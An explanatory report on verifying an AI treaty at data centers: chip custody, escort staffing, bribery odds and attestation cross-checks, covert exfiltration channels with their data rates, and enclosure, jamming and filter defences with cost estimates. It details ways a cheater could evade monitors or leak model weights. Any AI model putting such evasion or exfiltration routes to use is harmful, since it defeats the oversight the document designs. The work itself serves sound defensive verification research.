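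*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes a chain of custody in which inspectors would follow a random sample of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, using cameras and hard-to-counterfeit identifiers. Sampling keeps the work manageable and is suited to detecting large diversions. But a single altered server could matter inside a monitored data center, so every device there needs its own record.

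### From the factory to the loading dock

Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, according to the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Factory staff would handle the chips while inspectors watched and cameras recorded, and both sides would keep a register of every finished chip. This would prevent the factory from secretly making extra chips. Because anyone can copy a serial number, Scher and Thiergart suggest also identifying each chip by a secret key or by the manufacturing irregularities in its circuits.

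Custody is harder to establish for chips already in use. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions that existed, so an older chip's custody record would begin with its first inspection.

After the chips leave the factory, another company usually mounts them on boards with memory, power supplies and network cards. Tampering is probably easier at this stage than at the chip factory, because a worker can add a component with ordinary tools. Inspectors would have to watch the assembly, or at least examine the finished servers before sealing the crates.

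Nobody should open a crate in transit. Each carrier would sign for it and record its seal numbers and weight. Ruiloba Portilla mentions another protection: a server will not start until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know. This stops a thief but not a dishonest customer, who knows the secret. A treaty could split the secret between the owner and the verifier, so that a server could start for the first time only with both present. But the verifier could then keep the owner from using servers it had paid for, and any hidden component would still start with the rest of the server.

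### Installation

The parties would test some of the delivery, and then the owner's technicians would install the server while one person from each side watched. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies from hostile states, calls for the buyer to test a sample of chips before accepting them. The tests check whether a chip keeps the rest of the server out of its memory, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. Passing them shows that the security features work but doesn't rule out that someone has added something, so inspectors would also have to open some of the servers.

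The inspectors would then record the server's position in the rack, the identity of each removable part and what each cable connects to in a device inventory. The inventory should also cover switches, spare parts and the verifier's own equipment, because if legitimate devices are often missing from it, an unlisted device is no longer suspicious.

The building also needs an inspection record. Ruiloba Portilla describes checks during construction for hidden rooms and infrastructure that could hold undeclared computers. These checks would also help protect against links hidden in the walls before the guards arrived. Inspectors cannot easily make them in a finished building, so a system like Cankaya's, which is fitted to existing data centers, would have to rely on weaker evidence about the walls or require owners to open them up.

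### Gates, pairs and cameras

During normal operation, hardly anybody needs to touch a server. Equipment would enter and leave only through a few gates, where guards from both sides would check it against the inventory. This would prevent the owner from moving chips to a secret site or bringing in unlisted ones. Scher and Thiergart think existing fences and cameras are probably adequate if both sides can monitor them. They rate the feasibility of gate monitoring as "High" and estimate that it would take less than two years to design and introduce.

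A high rating means that they know of no major technological hurdle, not that anyone has tried the arrangement at an AI data center. They have low confidence in most of their estimates, all of which assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

Many commercial data centers rent space to several companies, and Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that an attacker in a shared building can walk in and plant a device or alter hardware. A monitored hall in such a building would need its own entrance, or the other tenants' technicians would have to follow the same access rules.

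At the entrance, Thiergart and colleagues require a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors with sensors that detect a second person slipping through. The mantrap also makes it harder to use somebody else's badge. Inside, at least two authorized people must be present at all times, so that a bribed or blackmailed employee is never alone with the machines.

Two employees of the owner would satisfy the two-person rule but give the verifier little added assurance, so under a treaty each pair would need one member from each side. A third guard, from a country both sides accept, could serve as a witness when the other two disagree about what happened. The INF inspectors are only a partial precedent for such teams because they had few rights inside the gate.

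Cameras would watch the racks between visits. Data centers already use them, but Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would more likely install their own than rely on the owner's. They want the cameras aimed at the chips, to show whether anybody removes, adds or modifies one. Owners should also accept this more easily than cameras that can see employees' screens. Scher and Thiergart group video surveillance with seals and special packaging as ways to reveal tampering, and rate the group's feasibility as "High", within one to five years. Ruiloba Portilla adds that the cameras must themselves be tamper-evident, that inspectors must check them on site, and that a sophisticated attacker may still get around them.

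Neither side should be able to change the door and camera logs on its own. Both sides' devices could sign each new entry and add it to a running fingerprint, like the one a chip keeps of its software. If the owner deleted an old entry, every later fingerprint would differ from the verifier's copy. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, a forum post about Cankaya's design, describes the same benefit of signatures for network taps, because neither side can forge a record the device never made or deny one it did make. But these measures protect only what the devices record. If somebody disables a door sensor, the log will miss later entries even though nobody has altered it, so the cameras have to cover the doors as well.

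### Repairs

Repairs give people a legitimate reason to open a server, which makes them the best cover for tampering. Thiergart and colleagues allow only employees with the highest of five clearance levels to enter the protected area unescorted. Everyone else, including a supplier's technician, needs a continuous escort with that clearance, and somebody must log everything the visitor does.

Escorts cannot reliably recognize every dangerous part. In its work on hidden signals, MIRI assumes that a state might conceal hardware inside a server well enough to expect a trained inspector to miss it. Keeping a stock of inspected spares inside the gate would make the escorts' job easier. The technician would take the new part from this stock and put the old one in a locked store, while the escorts checked both parts against the inventory and watched the technician's hands. The record would consist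 of the video, the names and times, the identities of both parts and a new attestation after the server restarted.

If the fault is hard to find, the technician could swap out the whole server and repair it later at a bench under better cameras. This would get the rack working sooner and leave less work to monitor in a crowded aisle.

Escorts also cause delays. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the cost of lost computing time already complicates decisions about how to contain a security incident. An operator losing money while a server sits idle until an escort arrives would have a similar reason to ask for exceptions, and a cheater could make the same request.

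### How many escorts 100,000 chips would need

No treaty has had to staff such repairs, but Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 gives a starting point. Scaled up to 100,000 chips, its record implies about 54 interruptions a day. If 78 percent come from hardware, the share Meta found among unexpected interruptions, there are about 42 hardware faults a day. The rest of the estimate depends on these assumptions:

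- Current chips fail as often as Meta's did. Newer designs could be better or worse.
- Half of the hardware faults need a person in the room, and a restart or remote repair fixes the others. This leaves 21 jobs.
- Fans, drives, power supplies and cables that fail without stopping a training run add another 21 jobs, for a total of 42.
- Each job takes two hours, from the gate to the final log entry.
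- One escort from each side attends. The technician does not count, because somebody working inside a server cannot watch an escort.
- Faults occur at random, day and night, and enough escorts are on duty to start at once at least 97 percent of the time.
- Each escort works 1,760 hours a year.

The average number of jobs in progress is

42 × 2 ÷ 24 = 3.5,

but random bunching means that seven pairs must be on duty. That makes 14 posts. A year has 8,760 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, and the site needs about 70 escorts, half of them from the verifier's side.

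The result depends heavily on the guesses about repairs. In the low case below, only one hardware fault in ten needs a visit and there is no other work. In the high case, every hardware fault needs a visit, other work doubles the total, and each job takes four hours.

| Case | Jobs a day | Hours per job | Pairs on duty | Escorts employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Middle | 42 | 2 | 7 | 70 |
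| High | 84 | 4 | 21 | 210 |

Leaving repairs until morning would reduce the number of escorts the site needs to about 37, because 11 pairs could escort technicians through all 42 jobs in one eight-hour shift. It would also make any movement in the hall at night suspicious. Leaving a day's faults overnight would idle about 0.3 percent of the site's 12,500 servers, at eight chips per server.

Suppose that, besides the escorts, two people guard each of two gates, two watch the cameras and two patrol. Those eight posts require 40 more employees, bringing the middle case to 110. At $200,000 each, all 110 would cost $22 million a year. If the hardware costs $40,000 per chip, or $4 billion in total, the staff would cost about 0.55 percent of that each year and nearly 3 percent over five years. Cankaya's limit for the whole verification system is 10 percent, and ideally 1 percent, so five years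 of staffing alone would exceed his ideal but not his limit.

Guarding the chips would cost more if they were spread over many buildings. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across several sites with little loss of efficiency, so verification would have to cover small data centers too. If the same chips were split among 20 buildings of 5,000 chips each, staffing the gates, cameras and patrols alone would take 800 people and cost $160 million a year. Over five years, that is 20 percent of the hardware's price. This cost is a strong practical reason to concentrate AI chips in fewer places, as Scher and Thiergart propose.

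Bribery is a risk even with a full staff. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that bribes could defeat security measures at the computers both sides use for checking, though they note that a prover already accepts this risk in its own data centers. If the owner has bribed two of the verifier's 35 escorts and the verifier assigns escorts at random, a bribed escort will attend about 2.4 of the 42 daily jobs on average, and the owner can wait for a convenient one.

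Sending two of the verifier's escorts to each job would double their number to 70. Even if the owner had bribed four of them, both escorts would be corrupt in only

(4/70) × (3/69) ≈ 0.25 percent of jobs,

or about one every ten days. Thirty-five more salaries would therefore buy a large reduction in risk, but not enough to do without cameras. The verifier should also announce assignments at the last minute, so that the owner cannot prepare for a particular pair.

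### Removal and destruction

Servers still need to be tracked after they leave service, because an owner could declare a working chip broken and send it to a secret site. If 5 percent of the chips in a 100,000-chip data center were reported as failed each year, the owner would have a plausible reason to remove 5,000. If one in five of those still worked, the owner would have 1,000 usable chips after a year and could, within a few years, reach the thousands that Baker and colleagues set as the threshold for large-scale work.

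The owner's technicians would remove the server, with the usual pair watching, and put it in a locked store. Somebody from each side would then confirm the identity of every chip and watch it being destroyed. Both would sign the record, and the treaty organization would withdraw each chip's certificate. Without a witness, the owner could keep a chip and destroy an imitation instead.

Destroying chips on site also protects the owner, since old storage drives may contain model weights. But the manufacturer may want failed chips back to find out why they failed. It could examine them at the site, or the custody rules could cover their return to the factory. Chips the owner wants to keep as spares are easier to supervise because, as Scher and Thiergart note, chips stacked on a table are plainly not running.

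### Comparing the door log with the attestations

Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes joining custody records, which show who touched a server, with attestations of what is running on it. The chips, processors and network cards in a data center can already attest to their identity and software, but these functions form a patchwork. Aarne wants to extend them to the entire facility and combine them with access controls that outsiders can verify and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view.

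His short talk does not specify how to match the records, but a simple procedure could compare gaps in a server's reporting with the door log and video. Suppose a server stops reporting at 2:10 a.m. and resumes at 2:50. If the door log shows that an escorted technician entered at 2:00, and the video shows the technician replacing a power supply, the records agree. If the log shows no entry, the cause may be a software fault, or somebody may have reached the server without being logged.

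The opposite mismatch, where the video shows a server without power while its attestations continue, could be more revealing. The reports must then be coming from somewhere else, like the NVIDIA attestation that Chuang and colleagues borrowed. The verifier could test for this by having an escort unplug a randomly chosen server and checking that its chips, and no others, stop attesting. An owner who was watching might stop the hidden chips' reports at the same moment, so passing the test would not rule out borrowing.

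A cheater would have to falsify the door log, the video and the attestations so that they match, and do so before both sides had signed them. This is harder than falsifying one record, but the sources are not fully independent, because the owner may be able to extract the signing keys of both cameras and servers.

Aarne expects commercial demand to help, because customers want proof that their data is safe and AI companies could show regulators that they continuously meet security requirements. Parts of the system might therefore exist before any treaty. He says the system still needs research on its protocols and physical security. He adds that it needs precise standards before governments can mandate it or make agreements about it.

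### Standards written for the operator

Standards for securing AI data centers have begun to appear. The IAPS report found none written specifically for them, but for a July 2026 workshop, the American standards institute NIST (2026) scheduled talks on three: a RAND standard for security level 3, a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the SL5 standard.

The levels come from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. They run from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Lisa Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart is the standard's first author and also co-wrote the MIRI report, so it's not surprising that the two documents share some measures.

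Much of SL5's physical security, including the mantraps, constant escorts and tests before delivery, would suit a treaty with little change, but its alarm rules need more care. The draft requires guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes where secret material lies in the open, and within 15 where it is locked in approved containers. An attack as quick as TEE.fail could be over within 15 minutes, and perhaps within five.

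The personnel rules are poorly suited to verification because they protect the operator from outsiders. The operator decides who gets the highest clearance, and its chief security officer or site manager certifies the facility. A foreign guard sent to monitor the operator for the verifier would presumably not get that clearance, and the operator's employees would have to escort and supervise the guard as a visitor.

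Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough for SL5, and suggest that companies may need the government's help. That help makes sense against foreign spies, but under a treaty it would tie the staff more closely to the government suspected of cheating. Each side would have to vet its own guards and let the other side reject any it distrusted.

States could use SL5 as a starting point for a treaty's security requirements, though meeting it would not show that a facility obeyed the treaty. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adapting a proven set of controls until a standard for AI data centers exists, and SL5 is a list of additions to NIST's general security catalog. A treaty could make further additions, mostly to change who does each job. Two officers, one from each side, would certify the building, and a rule requiring two authorized people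 would require one from each side.

Cost and timing will limit how widely such rules can apply. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes its design as unsuitable for general use, partly because it restricts physical access, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and warn that companies cannot meet some of its requirements, such as specially constructed buildings, at short notice. An agreement reached sooner would have to start with measures that fit existing buildings, mainly joint gates, escorts and cameras.

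## Closing the room to unmonitored connections

Guards and escorts can record every person and server that enters a data center, but radio signals can bypass them. Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for secret communication devices to others, although their network tap is informative only if nearly all traffic passes through it. The building therefore has to block other data connections, or at least make them very slow.

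MIRI's May 2026 study surveys the published research on unmonitored connections and sketches defenses that owners could add to existing data centers. Harack and colleagues had already warned that preventing wired connections to a data center is relatively easy, but preventing all useful electromagnetic signals is much harder.

### The paths around a tap

A signal can leave a group of servers as radio waves, light or sound, or through power lines, cooling pipes and hidden optical fiber. The data rates below come from published experiments and estimates, mostly gathered by MIRI. Several of the experiments used purpose-built equipment under favorable conditions, so they show what is physically possible, not what a server could normally do.

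| Path | Rate (bits per second) | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosure, added noise |
| Sound in air | 180,000 over 6 m | Metal sheets, inspection |
| Sound in metal | 17 million through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps, soft mounts |
| Power lines | Several million | Filters, added noise |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands (estimate) | Grounding, a break in the water |
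| Hidden fiber | Billions, as in ordinary network cables | Inspection |

The radio result is the most worrying because ordinary computer memory sent the signal without a hidden transmitter. If time were short, MIRI would first address radio and power lines, where a fast leak might not require special hardware. Magnetic fields and heat can get through a metal wall too, but they carry so little information (40 bits per second in one magnetic experiment) that MIRI does not address them.

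MIRI believes its list covers every kind of path fast enough to matter. It concedes that this is a strong claim and asks readers to look for omissions, because even a very good enclosure would not help against a path nobody had considered.

### Why a slow leak is tolerable

Rooms for government secrets are built to let almost nothing out, and Cankaya considers them unsuitable for mass deployment. A treaty verifier can accept more leakage in the server hall because the aim there is to make cheating unprofitable, not to keep a secret. MIRI therefore tolerates a few thousand bits per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits per second, moving it would take

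560 × 10^9 ÷ 5,000 = 1.12 × 10^8 seconds,

or about three and a half years.

Such a slow link is also nearly useless for ordinary training across several pods, which must keep exchanging updates about as large as the model. Even if the owner compressed each update a thousandfold, one exchange would take 31 hours. MIRI notes that some training methods need far less communication, though they are moderately less efficient, so the tolerable rate may fall as those methods improve.

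The three-year figure applies to a single pod. MIRI's example pod has eight racks with 72 chips each, so a site with 100,000 chips would have about 174 pods. If every pod held a copy of the same forbidden model and leaked a different part, the whole model would leak in about a week. The verifier would therefore need either to monitor traffic between pods, to stop a forbidden model from spreading, or to set a limit for the whole building.

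A forbidden model can also be useful without leaving the room. At one byte per character, 5 kilobits per second is enough for 625 characters a second, or roughly 9 million words a day. This is a tiny fraction of what a pod can write and too little for a service with millions of users, but it would be ample for weapons research or military planning. The owner could easily send in questions by hiding them in customers' requests, which Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge their tap cannot prevent. The limit therefore suits a treaty on training much better than a ban on particular uses, which Cankaya considers the hardest kind of rule to verify.

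Regular memory wipes would make it harder to steal a model. If inspectors had the pod's memory and drives overwritten once a month, the owner could get only about 2 percent of the 70-billion-parameter model out before the rest was erased. A wipe would have no effect on text that had already left the pod.

The monitored link also needs a limit on hidden data. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to isolate the prover's machines behind the verifier's device and measure how well permitted work can predict their output. Better prediction leaves less room for hidden data. At the earlier estimate of 0.1 bits per token for inexact re-computation, a pod of 576 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could hide about 115,000 bits per second in its ordinary answers. That is 23 times the rate MIRI would tolerate through the walls, so sealing the pod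 accomplishes little until re-computation is nearly exact.

### A limit set by physics

The Shannon-Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which anyone can reliably send data through a noisy channel:

C = B log₂(1 + SNR).

*C* is the rate in bits per second, and *B* is the width of the available frequency band in hertz. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the power of the signal at the receiver divided by the power of the noise there.

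MIRI applies this to a band 1 gigahertz wide, which the verifier wants to hold to 1 kilobit per second. Then

log₂(1 + SNR) = 1,000 ÷ 10^9 = 10^−6,

so

SNR = 2^(10^−6) − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10^−7.

The noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. This puts the signal about 62 decibels below the noise, since every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.

The theorem holds for any encoding the sender uses, so the verifier does not have to guess what encodings a national laboratory might invent. When the signal is this weak, spreading it over a wider band hardly helps the sender either, as long as the noise covers that band too. But the verifier still has to estimate how strong a transmitter the owner could hide, and add up the limits for all the channels.

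### Metal, noise and sensors

The ratio depends on three quantities that the verifier can influence. Let *P* be the strongest signal the owner could send without being noticed, *a* the fraction of it that gets through the barriers, and *J* the power of the noise at the receiver. Then

SNR ≤ *P* × *a* ÷ *J*.

Inspections and sensors lower *P*, metal and filters lower *a*, and a jammer, which transmits noise, raises *J*. Because the effects multiply, no single defense has to be excellent.

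Suppose a hidden transmitter in one rack sends a signal to a receiver in the next. The jammer keeps the signal 40 decibels below the noise, and a metal sheet between the racks weakens it by another 30. At 70 decibels below the noise, a 1-gigahertz band can carry at most 144 bits per second. If a gap in the sheet lets the signal through 20 decibels stronger, the limit rises to about 14,000 bits per second, nearly three times the tolerated rate.

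MIRI uses the same formula for signals leaving the pod, where it fits less well. If the jammer is inside the enclosure, the wall weakens its noise as much as the signal, so a receiver outside gets the same signal-to-jamming ratio as it would without the wall. The wall then helps only by making the signal faint compared with the noise outside. A verifier could add noise outside as well, but the enclosure would then no longer keep the jamming from disturbing others. MIRI leaves the legal problems of jamming for others to solve.

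A sheet of steel one millimeter thick absorbs practically all radio waves at the frequencies ordinary memory emits, so leaks come through doors and the openings for cables, air and water. Some enclosures built to American intelligence standards weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, but they don't have to let in the power and cooling that AI servers need. MIRI suggests cheaper enclosures in which every opening leads through a duct with at least two right-angle bends. Inspectors could check these enclosures by switching on a noise source inside and measuring what gets out.

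MIRI describes two ways to keep the verifier's own sensors working despite jamming. The jammer can pause briefly and unpredictably while the sensor listens, or the sensor can receive a copy of the noise and subtract it. Ordinary radio equipment has used subtraction to reduce its own noise by 39 decibels. Cankaya still lists a hardware demonstration for data centers as an open task, though he expects it to be easy for electrical engineers.

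An owner who learned to predict the noise could subtract it just as well. The noise generator is therefore another device in the owner's building whose secrets the verifier has to protect.

MIRI also suggests keeping the sensors' sensitivity secret, so that the owner doesn't know how faint a signal must be to go undetected. This would probably deter some cheating, but it conflicts with Cankaya's rule that both sides should check whether the sensors behave as specified. An owner worried about espionage is unlikely to accept a rival's antenna without knowing what it can detect.

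Power lines need separate treatment because a filter must let the power through. Commercial filters typically also pass other low frequencies, up to thousands of hertz. In a band of 10 kilohertz, a signal 100 times as strong as the noise could carry about 67,000 bits per second. MIRI's pod has 64 power cables, which together could carry 4.3 million bits per second. With added noise and sensors that subtract it, MIRI expects to reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still carry 3,200 bits per second, most of a limit of 5 kilobits per second, before counting any other path.

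MIRI would stop sound by leaving air between racks, mounting them on material that absorbs vibration, and letting the cooling water fall through open air into a transparent tank. The break in the water interrupts sound traveling through it, and the tank makes a hidden cable visible. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel.

Fiber is harder to deal with because the pod needs some of it. Even a tapped fiber could carry extra light that the tap doesn't record. The verifier could convert all outgoing light into electrical signals and back, which would let only the expected data through. This might take a handful of inexpensive parts for a pod that only answers customers. A pod used for training would need hundreds of fast ones, which MIRI estimates would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price.

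### Rack, pod or building

The verifier can draw the boundary around a rack, a pod or the whole building. A smaller boundary leaves less computing unobserved inside it, but the site needs more boundaries. The table assumes 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each, as in earlier examples, though newer chips would be faster. It uses the strict threshold of 10^24 operations from MIRI's draft treaty.

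| Boundary | Chips inside | Number needed | Time to reach the threshold inside | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 72 | 1,389 | 161 days | Open one rack |
| Pod | 576 | 174 | 20 days | Open a room of eight racks |
| Building | 100,000 | 1 | Under 3 hours | Take place inside the boundary |

A boundary around the building is the most convenient, because technicians can move freely inside and only the main connections need taps. But the owner could carry out a large forbidden training run inside without any of its internal traffic crossing a tap. The verifier would then have to rely on preventing the results from leaving the building, which has a great many walls, pipes and cables to check.

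Putting a boundary around each rack would leave the least computing unobserved. MIRI expects this to cost more than putting one around each pod but doesn't estimate the difference. The number of power cables to filter would stay about the same, so most of the extra cost would probably come from metalwork and the fast links between racks, which would now cross a boundary.

Pods are a reasonable compromise for answering customers. According to MIRI, the memory of one modern rack can hold more than two copies of even the largest models, and a pod serving customers exchanges only a few billion bits per second with the outside, which is cheap to monitor. However, operators often use one pod to read customers' questions and another to write the answers, with heavy traffic between them. The boundary would then have to enclose both pods, or the operator would have to put both kinds of machine in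 each pod.

This approach is harder to apply to training. Cankaya expects the verifier would have to either enclose the whole training cluster or tap the very fast links inside it, probably by checking random samples of the traffic. Engineers are still testing whether such taps work at the speeds of current equipment.

Repairs are the main practical weakness of a pod enclosure. At the earlier estimate of 42 repair jobs a day for 100,000 chips, each pod would need a visit about every four days. If a visit lasts two hours and the door stays open, an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second wireless link could send out the entire 70-billion-parameter model. An entrance built like a mantrap would keep the metal enclosure closed during repairs. The jammers and sensors would also have to stay on.

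Harack and colleagues would keep each pod at least a few feet from other equipment. They also suggest that a pod might be able to prove that a broken chip was off, so the owner could leave it in place. A sealed shipping container would be harder to maintain, because the owner would have to either put up with a fault or return the container to a joint inspection facility.

The parties could also enclose both the pods and the building, the same two places where Harack and colleagues would record traffic. A signal that escaped from a pod would still have to leave the building, although a receiver hidden in the hall could store it for a technician to carry out.

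### The room where secrets are audited

Slow leaks are tolerable elsewhere, but not in the small room where the parties re-run samples of the prover's work. The verifier's own computers handle the prover's secrets there, so the verifier is now the party to guard against. At 5 kilobits per second, those computers could send out a page of text in five seconds and a 256-bit encryption key in a twentieth of a second.

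Deterrence is also less useful in the audit room. A cheater in the server hall has to keep a slow leak hidden for years to obtain a model, but a thief in the audit room might need to succeed only once, and catching the thief later would not get the prover's secret back.

The prover could not rely on the verifier's noise either, because a verifier that generated the noise could subtract it from a recording, so the prover would presumably have to add its own. The verifier's radio sensors elsewhere in the building would be well placed to receive a signal from the room, which is another reason to let them send out only an alarm.

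Baker and colleagues single out wires and electromagnetic waves as ways equipment could leak information from such a facility. Cankaya has not settled how to power the room safely, and power lines are among the faster paths for leaks. The room is, however, small enough for the kind of enclosure that would be impractical for 174 pods. The parties would still have to decide how many rooms to build. A room at every data center would keep sensitive data on site, but each additional room is another place where secrets could leak.

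### What the materials would cost

MIRI estimates that materials for an eight-rack pod would cost between $35,000 and $150,000. At $4 million per rack, the pod is worth $32 million, so the materials would cost between 0.1 and 0.5 percent of its value. MIRI's summary uses a more cautious figure of below 1 percent. For the 174 pods in the example, the materials would cost about $6 million to $26 million.

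The estimate comes from three weeks of research, mainly reading, and MIRI labels it a work in progress. Nobody has built the design. The prices assume mass production for data centers worldwide, but workers currently assemble and test most high-grade power filters by hand, in small numbers. MIRI got the lower figure by adding up the prices of a filter's main parts and doubling the total. The raw steel for one enclosure is a minor expense by comparison, at less than $500, though cutting and assembling it would cost more.

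The materials would probably be affordable even if they cost several times as much. The larger uncertainty is in what the estimate omits. The guards and escorts in the earlier staffing example would cost $22 million a year, so after about 14 months they would have cost more than the highest estimate for materials. MIRI likewise expects guarding and inspection to cost more than the enclosure.

Installation could be expensive too, because the servers may have to stop during the work. If an owner writes off a $32 million pod over four years, each idle week costs about $150,000, as much as all the materials in MIRI's high estimate. Building the enclosure before the servers arrive would avoid this cost, but it would not help with data centers that already exist.

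MIRI doesn't estimate the effect on cooling. At 1,200 watts per chip, a pod of 576 chips gives off nearly 700 kilowatts of heat. Bends in the air ducts would make the fans work harder, and water that has fallen into an open tank would need another pump to repressurize it. These changes may be cheap, but a cooling failure would stop the whole pod.

### What a full-scale test would measure

A useful prototype would be a complete pod running at full power, because an empty metal box has no hot air to release, no cooling water and hardly any cables. Engineers would measure how much the enclosure weakened signals at each frequency, then repeat the measurements after several months of ordinary repairs, because the door seals might have worn or bent by then.

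Attackers would then hide equipment in some of the servers and try to run undeclared work and get the results out. The organizers would record the total rate at which data got out across all paths, and how long each attempt lasted before a sensor or inspector noticed. They would also have to run the sensors for long periods without an attack to measure the false alarm rate. With 174 pods, one false alarm per pod per month would mean almost six investigations a day.

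The test should also compare the pod with an unmodified one on measures including chip temperature, computing errors, speed and repair time. The comparison would provide the missing data on how much the modifications hinder the pod's operation, and show whether the jamming interferes with the servers. MIRI expects that it would not.

If skilled attackers never came close to sending out 5 kilobits per second, the result would support using taps to detect the large-scale removal of models. If they repeatedly sent out millions of bits per second without setting off an alarm, the tap's record would no longer be good evidence that a forbidden model had stayed inside, and the verifier would need better barriers or more control over the hardware in the pod.
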